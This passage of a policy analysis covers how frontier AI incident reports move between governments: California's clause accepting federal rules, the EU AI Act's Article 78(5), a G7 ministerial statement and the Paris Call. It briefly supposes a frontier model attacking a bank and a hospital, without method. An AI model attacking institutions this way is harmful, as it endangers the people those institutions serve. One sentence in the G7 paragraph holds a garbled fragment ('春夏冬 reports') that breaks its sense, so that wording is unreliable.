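California accepts compliance with another authority's rules in one situation, when its Office of Emergency Services has designated a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal rules must be intended to deal with catastrophic risk, and their requirements for incident reports must be at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rules instead. It does not have to send California a copy of each report, but breaking the federal rules becomes a violation of California law.

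The FRONTIER Act would probably qualify if Congress passed it in its current form, because it has a shorter deadline and broader definitions. A developer would have to weigh the convenience of filing once against having 3 days to file instead of 15. Congress has not passed a qualifying law, so this option is of little use for now.

The clause covers only federal rules, so California could not designate the EU's AI Act under it, however strict the European duties were. A report to New York does not count in California either, and under the AI Act, a report to an American state does not count as a report to the AI Office.

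### Sharing reports between governments

Governments could reduce the need for separate filings by sharing reports with each other, but their laws limit this. In California, the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services can send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies". Foreign governments are not on the list. A German regulator investigating the hospital attack might therefore have to rely on California sending its report to the US federal government, which would then have to pass it to Germany.

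California is even stricter about developers' summaries of the risks of using models in-house. The provision on sharing incident reports does not mention these summaries, and the Office of Emergency Services must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. Arnold and Llerena criticise such restrictions because the summaries may contain the earliest signs of a threat to national security. Secrecy protects trade secrets and stops attackers from learning about weaknesses, but a federal expert with a security clearance is unlikely to misuse either kind of information.

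The EU has a clearer route, since Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with authorities in countries with which they have confidentiality arrangements. Arnold and Llerena want the United States to use this route. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that American states exchange information through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. New York is well placed to try this because its AI office is part of its financial regulator.

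The chair's statement from the G7's online meeting on 20 October 2026 called for a coordinated approach to understanding, identifying and sharing information on the risks of frontier models and on incidents involving them, 春夏冬 reports. The ministers also discussed measures that developers could take at every stage, including before a model goes on the market. The Hugging Face hack happened at that pre-market stage, where the American definitions are weakest.

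The statement did not create a channel for incident reports. It favoured voluntary cooperation by developers through existing arrangements, such as standards organisations, the OECD's working group on AI governance and the Reporting Framework. The Reporting Framework is poorly suited to urgent warnings, because organisations normally update their reports once a year and the OECD publishes them. A report could show how a company prepares for incidents, but not that one is under way.

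Four G7 groups might also deal with an AI incident: one for digital policy, one for cybersecurity, one of financial regulators' cyber experts, and one run by the foreign ministries. If a model attacked a bank and a hospital in the same week, the finance experts might discuss the bank and the cybersecurity agencies the hospital without realising that the same model had caused both incidents. The high-level group that ministers considered would help to make that connection, particularly in a fast-moving emergency.

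The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed it, according to The Next Web. As signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to share alerts about serious incidents, although the US government has not signed. An alert from a company could reach Paris or Ottawa sooner than a confidential report that had to pass through California and Washington.

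Google and Meta have not signed the Call, and neither have the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based. In the Hugging Face hack, the Call would have given OpenAI a reason to warn other governments before publishing its blog post, but it would not have set a deadline.
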